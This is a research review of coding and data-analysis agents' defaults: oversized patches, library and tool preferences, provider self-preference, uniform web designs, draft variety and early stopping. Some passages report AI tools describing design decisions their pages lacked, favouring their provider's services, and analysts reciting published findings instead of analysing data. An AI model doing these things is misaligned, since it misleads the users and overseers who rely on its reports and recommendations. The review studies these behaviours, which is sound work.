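On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer. Tests made up 61% of the extra edits and documentation 13%. Outside the test files, the ratio was 1.09. The added tests were useful. When Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small bugs, the agents' tests caught 68% of them, while the projects' existing tests in the same files caught 46%. The extra edits were less desirable on DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks in five languages, because 58% of them were code.

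On average, 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch on SWE-bench Verified were unneeded. Bigger patches had proportionally more excess, so the share of all code blocks was higher, at about 26%. Developers also wrote code that the tests didn't need, and whether they wrote more or less of it than the agents depends on the definition:

| When a code block counts as needed | Unneeded in agents' patches | Unneeded in developers' patches |
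|---|---|---|
| Undoing it makes the benchmark's tests fail | 11.3% | 13.6% |
| As above, or it has the same effect as the developer's patch | 7.5% | 3.0% |
| As above, or it changes the program's behaviour in any way | 2.2% | 3.0% |

For the last two rows, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote small programs to run the code that the tests had missed. Judged by the benchmark's tests alone, 11 of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than the developers, and three Gemini Flash models left significantly more. By the middle definition, 12 models did worse than the developers and none did better.

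The middle definition is stricter for agents because it takes the developer's patch as the standard. A developer's changes in behaviour meet that standard automatically, while an agent's have to match it. But the bottom row is too generous, because it excuses any unrequested feature that has an effect. The definitions differ mostly on whether extra behaviour counts as waste, and a reviewer might welcome one additional check and reject another. Reviewers can't skip these blocks, since 89% of those the tests didn't need changed what the program did, for example by raising or suppressing an error.

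Writing the fix itself produced 83% of the unneeded code, while exploring and debugging produced only 4%. Stopping sooner would have helped little, because the agents had already written too much by the time their own tests first all passed. When Goel and colleagues rolled patches back to that point, the number of code blocks fell only from 7,419 to 7,269.

### Ways to remove the excess

Asking for a smaller change works well on single functions. When Zhu and colleagues added a request to keep as much of the original code as possible, the average excess across 50 model settings fell from 0.195 to 0.131, the added complexity fell by 27%, and the share of working repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points. The models could evidently make smaller repairs, so much of the excess came from their default behavior.

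Luo and colleagues, however, found that systems explicitly instructed to keep patches small changed 209% more lines than developers, while systems without that instruction changed 191% more. The two findings are compatible because Zhu and colleagues gave the same models the same tasks with and without the request, whereas Luo and colleagues compared different systems with different prompts. The systems' developers may have added the instruction where it was needed most. Systems that revised their patches changed 406% more lines than developers, compared with 96% more for the others, but for the same reason it is hard to say whether repeated revision causes longer patches.

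Training offers firmer evidence of a cause. Zhu and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning with the reward

r = 0.1 − excess for a repair that works, and −0.2 for one that fails

A working repair with an excess of 0.35 therefore receives a lower reward than a failed one. On kinds of fault that weren't in its training, the model repaired 78% of the programs with an average excess of 0.050. When the reward depended only on correctness, it repaired 74% with an average excess of 0.189. If a model is rewarded only for passing tests, the size of its repairs apparently depends on its existing tendencies. The same could be true of speed, which the experiment didn't reward or measure.

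Training on examples of minimal repairs was much less successful. After this training, the model repaired 93% of the programs with familiar kinds of fault but only 46% of those with new kinds, and its score on a general programming test fell from 32.6% to 17.7%. Reinforcement learning left that score almost unchanged.

Another approach is to shorten a patch after the agent has finished. Luo and colleagues trained a model with 27 billion parameters to rewrite long patches concisely. Across four systems, it reduced the average excess in changed lines from 242% to 4%. A more cautious version kept the shorter patch only if it passed the benchmark's tests. This left an excess of 19%, but each system solved 23 to 42 more tasks than before, so the model was repairing some faulty patches as well as shortening good ones. Asking Claude 4.5 Sonnet to shorten the patches reduced the number of solved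 tasks by 29 to 44 per system.

Outside a benchmark, the tests that define success usually aren't available. Goel and colleagues tried two methods that don't need them. In the first, they asked the model to justify every change and drop any it couldn't justify. In the second, they undid each changed block in turn and left it out if the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests still passed.

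| Method | Removed code that was really unneeded | Unneeded code that it removed | Patches that still solved the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reviews its own changes | 66% | 36% | 98% |
| Undo blocks while tests pass | 46% | 67% | 89% |

Undoing blocks was possible for only 2,495 patches, so the rows cover different samples. Testing finds more of the excess code than the model's own review, but it also removes code whose purpose no available test covers. Because it breaks one patch in nine, the model's own review is the safer choice for a project whose tests cover little of its code.

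### What a finished program leaves out

A model that solves the duplicate problem with nested loops gets the same score whether it can't use a hash set, favors loops or stopped at the first method it found. Asking again with a list of 100,000 items would help show whether it can use a hash set. If it does, loops were its default and not the limit of its ability. Most efficiency benchmarks can't make this distinction because they use one standard prompt, which makes Zhu and colleagues' comparison of two prompts especially informative.

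Most of these comparisons also exclude failures. Islam and colleagues measured energy use only on problems that all the models in a group had solved, and the studies of long patches considered only successful ones. This excludes naive methods that are too slow to finish and fixes that are too small to work. The results therefore probably understate how often models choose something too simple, especially on hard tasks.

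Finally, a benchmark fixes many choices in advance. It specifies the programming language, and a repair task also comes with an existing design and set of libraries. Models have much more room to follow their own defaults when a user asks for a new application without specifying these.

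## Audits of the tools, languages and designs models pick

Researchers audit a model's defaults by writing many requests that name no product, such as "i need a database, what should i use", sending each one several times, and recording what the model recommends, imports or installs. Few audits also establish that another option would have suited the task better, so most can identify a model's default but can't show that it reflects a bias.

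### Languages and libraries

In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) audited eight models, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several small open models. They asked each model 100 times to write the initial code for each of five new projects, including a trading platform that had to react very quickly and a library for parallel processing. They considered Python a poor fit for all five because it runs slowly and handles parallel work inefficiently.

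Python was the most used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project (58%). JavaScript was the most used in eight, and no model used Rust, a fast language designed to prevent memory errors. For the trading platform, Python appeared in 82% of answers on average, and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually chose another language (Java or C++).

Twist and colleagues also prompted the models to rank the best languages for each project. The top recommendation matched the language that the model had used most in only 7 of 40 cases. Models rarely ranked Python highly for these projects and sometimes left it out. They had evidently learned that other languages suit such work, but this had little effect on the code they wrote. Similarly, GPT-4o described a distribution correctly but couldn't sample from it.

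The preference for Python could reflect its simplicity, since Python programs tend to be short, or how widely it is used. The phrase "initial code" may also have contributed, since it can mean a prototype, for which Python is reasonable even if the finished system needs C++.

Competing libraries make a better test because they often take about the same effort to use. The Python libraries pandas (2010) and Polars (2020) both work with tables, but on 525 short programming tasks, the models used pandas for 58% and Polars for none. For a web server project, 88% of answers used Flask (2010) and 9% used FastAPI (2018). Neither pandas nor Flask is clearly simpler than its rival, which suggests that the models favoured what was common. Twist and colleagues judged the newer libraries' momentum by growth in GitHub stars, which measures popularity, so the comparison doesn't show that the newer libraries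 were better for these tasks.

The models also imported NumPy, a library for numerical arrays, in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution didn't use it. An unneeded import adds a dependency on outside code, although it can also make the program shorter. The prompt required an external library, which could have encouraged such imports, but less strict prompts produced similar preferences. Each model used 32 to 39 different libraries. Twist and colleagues consider this surprisingly few, but the reference solutions used just 34, so the number alone is not evidence of a narrow range.

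Agents working in real projects use a much wider range of libraries. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests, or proposed code changes, by five coding agents. The agents imported 3,988 different external libraries but added a new dependency in only 1.3% of pull requests, so most of the variety probably came from libraries the projects already used. The agents may have added few dependencies because they prefer simplicity, or because, as Twist and Zhang point out, agents often have trouble installing packages.

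### What Claude Code installs

A new project leaves more choices open. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, ran Anthropic's coding agent on four projects with little existing code: a Next.js web application, a Python data service, an invoicing application that runs in the browser, and a command-line tool. The requests covered 20 categories, such as databases and payments, with five wordings for each. Three Claude models each answered every applicable request three times, giving 2,430 responses, of which 2,073 contained an identifiable main choice.

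Amplifying, the audit's publisher, has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells developer-tool companies measurements of how often coding agents choose their products, along with playbooks for improving the results (Amplifying, 2026). Companies have more reason to buy these if they believe agents decide which products succeed. The audit does describe its method in detail and list its weaknesses, one of which is that Claude Code extracted the choices from its own responses.

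Claude Code had very strong defaults for some tasks. It chose GitHub Actions in 152 of 162 responses about automated testing and release and a rival in the other ten, which gives a Shannon entropy of only 0.33 bits. It chose Stripe in 64 of 70 responses about payments.

Choices of package manager, the program that installs JavaScript libraries, varied much more. Models chose pnpm, the most common option, in 56% of responses, and the entropy was 1.47 bits. Yet when the same model received the same request for the same project three times, all three answers agreed 93% of the time. Most of the variation therefore came from differences between requests, especially their wording. Auditors who repeated a single wording would have seen a nearly fixed choice and might have mistaken it for a general default.

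Custom code was the most common answer overall, with 252 choices, or 12% of the total. It appeared in 12 of the 20 categories but clearly led only in feature flags (69%), which are switches that turn parts of a program on or off, and authentication (48%), which checks who is logging in. Ong and Vikati checked 50 of the custom-code answers by hand and judged about 80% of them genuine, so the true share is probably closer to 10%. Custom code also ranks first partly because it can be chosen in any category, while GitHub Actions can be chosen in only one.

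The models often chose other tools over established ones. Redux, a long-standing library for keeping track of an application's data, was never the main choice in 88 responses. The models chose Jest, an established testing tool, in seven responses and the newer Vitest in 101. For database code in the Next.js project, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose Prisma 79% of the time, while Opus 4.6 always chose the newer Drizzle. Each model's figure comes from at most 15 responses. Ong and Vikati suspect that more recent training data explains the shift, but they can't separate the effect of a tool's quality from the effect of its frequency in that data.

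Claude Code also adapted its choices to the project. It always recommended hosting the two web front ends on Vercel but chose Railway for the Python service in 82% of responses. However, the audit didn't systematically vary requirements such as the budget or the number of users.

### Custom code or an outside tool

Later Claude models wrote more custom code. In July 2026, Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* repeated the requests with Claude Fable 5 and compared the results with earlier runs. Custom code made up 163 of Fable's 761 identifiable choices, or 21.4%.

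| Custom code, % of choices | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 categories | 11 | 13.7 | 20.5 | 21.4 |
| Caching | 0 | 33 | 46 | 57 |
| Logging and error tracking | 12 | 32 | 35 | 42 |
| Forms | 18 | 27 | 59 | 48 |
| Authentication | 52 | 42 | 50 | 64 |
| Email | 32 | 17 | 32 | 34 |
| Feature flags | 66 | 78 | 75 | 71 |

The increase was largest for caching, or storing recent results so the program doesn't have to compute or fetch them again. Results for email and feature flags changed little between Sonnet 4.5 and Fable. Fable and Opus 4.8 agreed on whether to use custom code for 95% of the prompts that both answered, so the habit isn't limited to one model. Both models come from Anthropic, though. Amplifying tested them months after the others, so changes to the Claude Code program could also have contributed to the increase.

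Fable's explanations show that it knew the alternatives. It named Redis, a widely used data store, as the later replacement for all 16 of its hand-written caches. Overall, it named a product that could replace 53 of the 163 custom solutions. For one cache, Fable reasoned that the program's own memory was enough while the service ran as a single process. In another case, it wrote its own login system because the outside service needed an account and keys that only the user could create. Custom code can therefore reflect what an agent can finish alone.

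The share of custom code also depends on which categories the auditor asks about. Amplifying's *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (2026) compared Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, with OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3, in a largely different set of 12 categories. Custom code made up 33% of Claude Code's choices and 28% of Codex's. In the earlier set of categories, it made up only 13.7% of Opus 4.6's choices, so none of these percentages measures a general tendency to write custom code. The two agents had the same top choice in seven of the 12 categories, and in six of those it was custom code.

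Professional developers sometimes forgo ready-made frameworks too. *Harness Engineering* (2026) examined the source code of 11 coding agents, about four million lines, and found that none used the popular agent-building frameworks in its production code. Google's Gemini CLI uses neither of Google's own frameworks.

### Whether custom code is simpler

For a cache in a small program, custom code is simpler by most measures. A few dozen lines can store results and delete them after a set time, with nothing to install. Redis needs fewer lines in the project, but someone has to run, secure and monitor a separate server.

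The advantage shrinks as the program grows. Suppose the forecasting service for the 200 shops runs as two processes, each with its own cache, and a manager corrects a forecast. The process that handles the correction can update its own cache, but the other may keep showing the old forecast until its copy expires. Keeping the two copies consistent takes extra code, while a shared Redis server would give both processes the same forecast.

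Authentication is harder to keep simple. A custom login system avoids an outside dependency, but the team has to write and maintain code to reset passwords and cancel stolen sessions, and fix any security faults itself. In the invoicing application, 60% of Fable's authentication choices were custom systems that used the browser's local storage. A check that runs only in the browser can't protect data on a server, because users control their own browsers. This project had no server, so such a login could serve as a placeholder, but it would need replacing once there was private data to protect. Amplifying advises developers to accept a custom cache but take a second look at custom authentication.

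Custom code can also be more elaborate than the request required. For the same short request to add feature flags, Opus 4.6 planned a basic configuration file with a few utilities, while Fable built a registry of flags with overrides, restrictions by subscription plan and a web page component. The audit counts both as custom code, so the rise from 11% to 21.4% could be a move towards simplicity if measured by dependencies, or towards complexity if measured by the amount of code the team has to maintain.

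### Preference for the provider's own services

Agents may also default to tools that their developers own. In the comparison of the two agents, Codex chose Statsig, a feature-flag service that OpenAI had bought, in 27% of feature-flag responses, while Claude Code never did. Claude Code chose Bun, a program for running JavaScript that Anthropic had bought, in 63% of responses, compared with 13% for Codex. Amplifying describes these gaps as correlations, since differences in training data or documentation could also produce them.

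Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, used a more careful comparison. They gave 13 models 20 kinds of programming task that needed an outside service, such as translation or file storage, and for which several companies offered comparable products. Ten of the models had links to one of those companies, and three served as controls. The bias is the difference between two shares:

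bias = share of answers using the linked company's services − average share among the control models

If a Google model uses Google's services in 60% of its answers and the control models do so in 40%, the bias is 20 percentage points. Subtracting the controls' share largely removes the effect of a service's general popularity.

Six of the ten linked models showed a significant bias when they wrote code in a single reply. The largest bias was 18.8 points, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it rose to 39.2 when the model worked as an agent building a ten-file project. Listing the alternatives in the prompt didn't reliably reduce the bias. The services' popularity doesn't fully explain these preferences, which may have nothing to do with simplicity.

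Early choices also tended to persist. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service in the first file, Google's services made up 90.3% of its choices in later files that did unrelated jobs. Persistence was still 66% to 87% for the three models Catal and colleagues tested by revealing the tasks one at a time, which suggests that planning the whole project around one company in advance isn't the full explanation. Using one company's services gives a team fewer accounts and bills to manage, but it also makes switching harder. Catal and colleagues didn't measure the cost of switching or the reasons for the choices, and they don't claim that the chosen services were worse.

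### Web pages that look alike

According to Anthropic's *Improving frontend design through Skills* (2025), language models asked for a landing page without further guidance usually produce one with the Inter font, purple gradients on a white background and little animation. Anthropic attributes this to "distributional convergence", in which models without other instructions reproduce the safe, inoffensive designs that dominate the web pages in their training data. Typicality bias in human ratings could reinforce this tendency.

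Anthropic gives no counts to support this explanation. A preference for simplicity would account for the sparse animation but not for the gradients, since a plain background is simpler.

The proposed remedy is about 400 tokens of written instructions to avoid overused fonts and purple gradients, and to use distinctive type, a coherent colour scheme, a few prominent animations and backgrounds with some depth. Claude loads the instructions as a "skill", a document it reads only when relevant to the task, so they don't take up space in unrelated requests. Anthropic shows three pairs of pages made with and without the skill. The pages made with it are clearly more distinctive, but three selected examples aren't enough to establish how often the skill works.

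Anthropic warns that, given this guidance, Claude tends to settle on other common choices, such as the font Space Grotesk. A shorter prompt in the same article recommends Space Grotesk, among other fonts, so naming good examples may itself lead Claude to overuse them.

Some plain designs are due at least partly to the software around the model. Claude's chat application could display a web page only if the page was a single file, and the whiteboard and task-manager programs Claude wrote under that limit were very basic. Anthropic then supplied scripts that let Claude work with several files and standard components before packing everything into one file. With the scripts, Claude made a whiteboard that could draw shapes and text, and a task manager with categories and due dates.

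In *Design Theater*, Imteyaz, Imteyaz and colleagues (2026) gave 24 design tasks to ChatGPT, Claude, Firebase Studio, Vercel's v0 and Bolt to measure how alike the resulting designs were. Their Design Homogeneity Index consists of three distances between the pages that two tools produce for the same task. A lower distance means the pages are more alike.

| Distance | Basis of comparison | Averages for the ten pairs of tools |
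|---|---|---|
| Visual appearance | an image model's numerical summary of each screenshot | 0.119 to 0.151 |
| Colour | how far one page's mix of colours must shift to match the other's | 20.6 to 39.7 |
| Layout | edits needed to turn one page's structure into the other's | 0.181 to 0.211 |

Imteyaz and colleagues conclude that the tools vary more in colour than in appearance and layout, where they converge, because the ranges for those two are narrow. But a narrow range shows only that every pair of tools is about equally far apart, which could also be true of five very different designs. A baseline would help, such as human designers' pages for the same tasks or one tool's pages for different tasks. Imteyaz and colleagues acknowledge that they have no human baseline and that their ban on outside libraries may have made the pages more alike.

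The same study has stronger evidence of pages that are too simple. Eight of the tasks concerned interaction, and each implied two design principles, such as preventing errors or showing users what the system is doing. ChatGPT's pages followed six of these 16 principles, pages from Claude, v0 and Bolt followed one each, and Firebase Studio's followed none. The tools did much better on tasks about structure, where Claude's pages followed 13 of 16. On the interaction tasks, the tools may have missed requirements that the prompts only implied, or left out behaviour that takes more work without libraries. Users who read the tools' explanations could overlook the omissions, since about a quarter of the design decisions the tools described weren't fully present in the finished pages.

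Web design was becoming more uniform long before these tools existed. Imteyaz and colleagues cite a study in which differences in layout between websites fell by more than 30% after 2007, largely because designers adopted shared libraries such as Bootstrap. A model trained on these pages could reproduce their uniformity.

Users' behaviour may add to this bias. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding*, reviewed 63 sources and tried six tools that build websites from informal descriptions. They argue that people without design training often accept the first plausible page because revising it takes effort and they lack the confidence to reject it. In their example, models produced a sparse, minimalist page for a Japanese retail chain and justified the style as a cultural preference, although Japanese web design tends to favour dense information.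 The example is an illustration rather than a measurement, but the simpler default is probably wrong for that audience.

Shin and colleagues recommend "productive friction", meaning deliberate pauses for the user to make a choice. For example, if a café owner in São Paulo requested a website, the tool would show contrasting local styles for the owner to choose from before writing any code. Shin and colleagues haven't tested whether these pauses produce more varied or more suitable websites.

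## Records of agents doing data analysis and machine learning

An audit records what a model picked. An agent's run log also records what the agent tried first, which errors it met and when it stopped, so a reader can detect early stopping that isn't visible in the final choice.

A log can't show what the model would have done under other instructions, and a scaffold usually contains many instructions about how to search.

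### First drafts on Kaggle tasks

*What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025) analysed 11,000 runs on MLE-bench, a benchmark of 75 tasks from Kaggle competitions. Each agent paired one of six language models with a scaffold from the AIDE or AIRA family, and had 24 hours per task to write, run and revise its code.

Agents began with up to five drafts, each a different attempt at the whole task. The researchers noted which type of model the agent planned to train in each draft, such as boosted trees or a convolutional network (a neural network that scans images for local patterns), and calculated the Shannon entropy of these choices. For example, two drafts with boosted trees, two with convolutional networks and one with a transformer have an entropy of 1.52 bits. Five drafts with five different model types have an entropy of 2.32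 bits.

Agents with higher entropy won medals more often. (A bronze medal requires finishing in the top 10% of a contest with at least 1,000 teams, but only in the top 40% of one with fewer than 250.) Agents running o3 or either of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models planned an average of 3.5 types of model in their first five drafts and did well, while agents running Llama Maverick, Devstral or CWM planned 2.8 and did worse. A stronger model may know more methods and also write better code, so this correlation is weak evidence that variety itself helps agents win medals.

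Entropy measured across a whole benchmark can also miss rigid habits. An agent that always used boosted trees for tables and convolutional networks for images would score about one bit on an even mix of table and image tasks, although it never considered an alternative on any of them. Audran-Reiss and colleagues also counted the model types within a single task's drafts, which avoids this problem.

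### The same model in different scaffolds

The scaffold strongly affected how varied the drafts were. Audran-Reiss and colleagues compared AIDE with AIRA-Greedy on 22 of the tasks, using o3 in both.

| First drafts by o3 | AIDE | AIRA-Greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Leading types of model | boosted trees and convolutional networks, 70% | convolutional networks, transformers, boosted trees and hybrids, 68% |
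| Specific models that account for 43% of drafts | two (LightGBM and EfficientNet) | nine |
| Image tasks: share of three prominent models | 75% | 38% |

In AIDE, o3 mostly drafted solutions that used boosted trees or convolutional networks. Its drafts varied much more in AIRA-Greedy, so the narrowness can't be a fixed property of o3. Boosted trees and convolutional networks are common choices on Kaggle, but a linear model would be simpler than either.

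AIRA-Greedy's standard prompts probably account for some of the difference. They include descriptions of the agent's earlier drafts and instructions to vary its approach. They also specify a minimal first idea, two moderately complex ones and two advanced ones. An agent that opens with a very basic model under these instructions is following the prompt, so its log is not evidence of a simplicity bias.

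Scaffolds have a similar effect on research proposals. In *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2 propose ideas on 40 scientific topics, using five methods that ranged from a single prompt to agents that search the literature. Three other language models rated the ideas from 1 to 10. GPT-5.4's average originality ranged from 4.69 to 7.16 across methods, while the two models never differed by more than 0.97 under the same method. GPT-5.4 scored higher than GLM-5.2 with a single prompt (6.38 against 5.60) but lower inside a scaffold called The AI Scientist (4.69 against 5.66).

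The ratings are rough, with a correlation of less than 0.4 with experts' ratings. GPT-5.4's least original set of ideas scored higher for feasibility than its most original set (7.90 versus 4.37). A study that runs one model in one scaffold can't show whether the model or the scaffold is responsible for an unoriginal idea.

### Asking an agent for similar ideas

Audran-Reiss and colleagues tested whether variety causes better results by running DeepSeek R1 on the 22 tasks, ten times each, in two AIRA scaffolds. AIRA-Greedy always works on the best solution so far. AIRA-MCTS uses Monte Carlo tree search, which also devotes some attempts to less explored solutions. For the low-variety version, the researchers removed the instructions about complexity and the request to vary the approach, and told the model to propose ideas similar to its earlier drafts.

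As intended, the share of tasks whose first five drafts used at most two types of model rose from 40% to 70% after the change. The medal rate fell by 6.9 percentage points with AIRA-Greedy and by 8.4 with AIRA-MCTS.

About half of this loss came from two tasks on converting written English and Russian into spoken form. The low-variety agents repeatedly tried to use T5, a pretrained language model, and ran out of time. Ordinary agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other drafts to fall back on. Across all tasks, the share of runs with a valid submission fell from 98% to 92% with AIRA-Greedy and to 90% with AIRA-MCTS.

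Trying several types of model can therefore protect an agent against being unable to implement one of them. Suppose an agent has an independent 50% chance of being able to implement each type, and repeated attempts at a type it can't implement always fail. Five drafts of one type then give it a 50% chance of producing a working program. Spreading the drafts across two types raises that to 75%, and across five types to 97%, without any draft having to be more ingenious than the others. Variety helps much less when the agent is competent. If it has a 95% chance of being able to implement each type, trying a second type raises its chance of success only from 95% to 99.75%.

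The T5 failures also don't fit simplicity bias, because T5 is an ambitious choice and the agents' mistake was to persist with it.

The experiment changed more than variety. The low-variety agents also lost the complexity instructions, which had asked for a minimal first draft and two advanced ones at the end. That change alone could have lowered their medal rate. Audran-Reiss and colleagues found that agents which spent longer on each working solution won more medals, and they took this as a sign that complex solutions perform better. Keeping the complexity instructions in both versions, and changing only whether the drafts should be similar, would separate the effect of variety from the effect of those instructions.

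Another experiment removed all of AIRA-Greedy's mechanisms for encouraging variety and changed the temperature instead. This had no effect on the medal rate. The result is hard to interpret because temperature may have affected the quality of the code as well as the range of ideas.

### A simple hill-climber and a complex tree search

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark, found no link between variety and success. It tested six agents on 18 machine-learning research tasks, such as making an image classifier reliable on unfamiliar kinds of pictures. All six agents used GPT-5.4 and the same code editor, which removes two of the usual differences between scaffolds. Each agent attempted each task three times, with 100 steps per attempt. A step is one test of a modified program.

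The simplest agent, Autoresearch, is a greedy hill-climber. It makes a change, keeps it if the validation score improves and otherwise discards it. The most elaborate, The AI Scientist v2, searches a tree of solutions in four stages and keeps a journal of past experiments. An agent's score is its improvement over a baseline program divided by the difference between the best and worst possible results, so raising accuracy from 60% to 70% counts as 0.10.

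Zou and colleagues measured variety by converting each version of the code into a numerical summary and counting clusters of similar versions. They also divided the tasks into nine where small changes often helped ("dense" opportunities) and nine where such changes rarely helped ("sparse"). The group averages below come from their task-by-task results.

| Agent | Clusters per 100 valid steps | Dense tasks | Sparse tasks | All tasks |
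|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 (tree search) | 4.7 | 0.318 | 0.067 | 0.193 |
| Autoresearch (hill-climbing) | 3.4 | 0.349 | 0.035 | 0.192 |
| AIDE (tree search) | 3.6 | 0.300 | 0.056 | 0.178 |
| OpenEvolve (evolutionary search) | 8.0 | 0.239 | 0.062 | 0.151 |
| The AI Scientist v1 (separate chains of ideas) | 6.3 | 0.231 | 0.033 | 0.132 |
| AIRA (Monte Carlo tree search) | 4.1 | 0.219 | 0.044 | 0.132 |

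Autoresearch had the least variety and nearly the best overall result. Across all 324 runs, the rank correlation between variety and improvement was 0.012, indistinguishable from zero. Runs that moved far from the baseline program did slightly better (correlation 0.115), and so did runs whose changes kept to a few directions.

The correlation pools tasks with very different scores, though. The agents' average scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.97 on a task about making a language model forget information, and from 0 to 0.054 on one about training with a privacy guarantee. These differences between tasks could hide a modest benefit of variety within each task. The ranking at the top is also uncertain, because results varied a lot between attempts. On one task, The AI Scientist v2 averaged 0.349 with a standard deviation of about the same size.

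Greedy search seems to be a poor choice for sparse tasks. Autoresearch was the best of the six agents on dense tasks, but on sparse ones it achieved about half the improvement of The AI Scientist v2. A hill-climber discards any change that doesn't help immediately, including changes that would help only after further work. Zou and colleagues calculated how dense each task was from the same runs, so the argument is somewhat circular. They also tested an agent that climbs greedily until it stops improving and then develops several of its best solutions in parallel. It averaged 0.208, the highest of all the agents, but only by a small margin.

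### Why variety helped in one benchmark and not in the other

The most convincing explanation is that agents start from different points on the two benchmarks. On MLE-bench, an agent starts with a description and some data, and if it can't get its chosen type of model working, it has nothing to submit. About half the loss on MLE-bench came from two text tasks where this happened. On FML-bench, every agent starts with a working program, and a bad idea uses up one of 100 steps, so protection against total failure is much less useful.

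The studies also measured different things. Audran-Reiss and colleagues counted the types of model planned in the opening drafts, whereas Zou and colleagues looked at the code throughout the run. An agent that drafted five types of model and then spent 95 steps refining the best one would have high variety by the MLE-bench measure and low variety by the FML-bench measure, and this may well be a good way to work.

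The language models also differed. GPT-5.4 is much newer than DeepSeek R1 and presumably fails less often when it implements an idea. Audran-Reiss and colleagues expected that better coding ability would make variety less necessary as protection against failed implementations, but thought variety might become more important for exploring solutions. FML-bench's results so far offer little support for this greater importance for exploration, except perhaps on the sparse tasks.

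An agent would do well to draft several kinds of forecast for the 200 shops if it starts with an empty folder. If it inherits a working LightGBM program, it can reasonably make one small change at a time until the error stops falling.

### Stopping too soon

A greedy agent can keep improving its solution late in a run. Autoresearch found its best solution at step 91 on average, later than any other agent on FML-bench. It made 19% of its gains in the second half of the run, compared with 30% for The AI Scientist v2. Both agents would have missed these gains if they had quit after 50 steps, but they couldn't quit because the scaffold fixed the number of steps.

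Agents that decide when to finish can stop too soon. *Why Do Open-Source LLMs Struggle with Data Analysis?* (Zhu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) examined 354 wrong answers to data-analysis questions. Most came from reasoning errors, such as a wrong hypothesis or ending the analysis too early, and only a small fraction came from faulty code. However, longer analyses weren't reliably better training data. A small model answered 23.9% of DiscoveryBench questions correctly after training on about 1,000 analyses of two or three turns, compared with 18.4% after training on a similar number with six or more turns. On the other test, QRData, the two versions scored almost the same. The study focused on small open models that are now well out of date, so it is better evidence that early stopping happens than of how often it happens today.

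Epoch AI, a research group, has more recently tested models on its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) used tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and applied the standards they expect of human colleagues. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) then tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, and found that none met the standard for employees.

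Neither result reveals how often a model settled for its first attempt, since a model can also fall short because it lacks a skill.

Epoch's tasks come from a single organisation, but they are closer to ordinary research than a Kaggle contest is. On Kaggle, an agent can see from its validation score that its first attempt was mediocre, whereas an agent writing a research plan has no such score and has to judge for itself whether to try again.

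### Many analyses of one data set

In statistical analysis, too, the data rarely show which of several defensible methods is best. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) found that independent AI analysts often disagree. They would tend to reach the same conclusion if models always ran the same routine regression.

Their study follows a well-known exercise in which 29 teams of human researchers used one data set to investigate whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty of the teams found significant evidence of bias. Bertran and colleagues reused that data set and added two others, one on whether AI assistance slows programmers down and one on television news and political views. For each data set, they specified the hypothesis and the quantity to estimate, and the AI analysts decided how to clean the data, which variables to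 adjust for and which statistical model to fit.

Another model audited all 4,946 runs and accepted 3,303. Even among the accepted runs on television news, some estimates were positive and others negative. The analysts had chosen different numbers of control variables, types of regression and ways of calculating standard errors, and only some had combined survey years.

Bertran and colleagues created much of this variety deliberately. They used four language models at a temperature of 1 and gave the analysts five personas, ranging from one that was told the hypothesis was implausible to one encouraged to search for a significant result. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between these two personas, depending on the data set. Merely describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made much less difference.

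The study therefore shows that models can produce many different analyses, but they may still default to a narrow range. The best evidence about a default would be the variation among runs by one model with the neutral persona. About 30 such runs per data set passed the audit. In the pilot runs, some analysts took the extreme shortcut of repeating published findings from memory instead of analysing the data.

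An agent's final report leaves out the analyses it tried and abandoned. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) also recorded these, for agents studying how immigration affects support for welfare. Each analysis involved seven decisions, such as how to measure immigration, which countries to include and which statistical method to use. The measure of immigration influenced the result most, but no single decision determined whether the estimate was positive or negative. Agents given personas with opposing beliefs tended to make choices that favoured those beliefs.

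Such a log could show that an agent tried ten regressions and reported the one that suited its instructions. In the final report, that regression might look like a routine first choice.

### Choosing what to predict

Before choosing a method, an analyst has to decide what to estimate. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) tested 11 models on this decision in child welfare, healthcare and employment. In the child-welfare task, hotline workers decide whether to investigate a report about a child. They need to know the risk of a further report if they don't investigate, but the records include children whose risk fell because of an investigation.

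For example, suppose that children in group A have a 40% risk without an investigation and 10% with one, and that workers investigated 80% of them. The recorded rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%. Children in group B have a 20% risk without an investigation and 10% with one, and workers investigated 10% of them, so their recorded rate is 19%. A model trained on all the records ranks group B as riskier, although group A's risk without an investigation is twice as high.

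In symbols, let X be what is known about a child, T = 1 if workers investigated, Y the recorded outcome and Y(0) the outcome without an investigation. The obvious program estimates E[Y | X], the average recorded outcome. The workers need

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

which a program can estimate by training only on children whose cases nobody investigated. The equation holds if, among children with the same X, the decision to investigate was unrelated to the risk without an investigation. There must also be some uninvestigated children for every X of interest.

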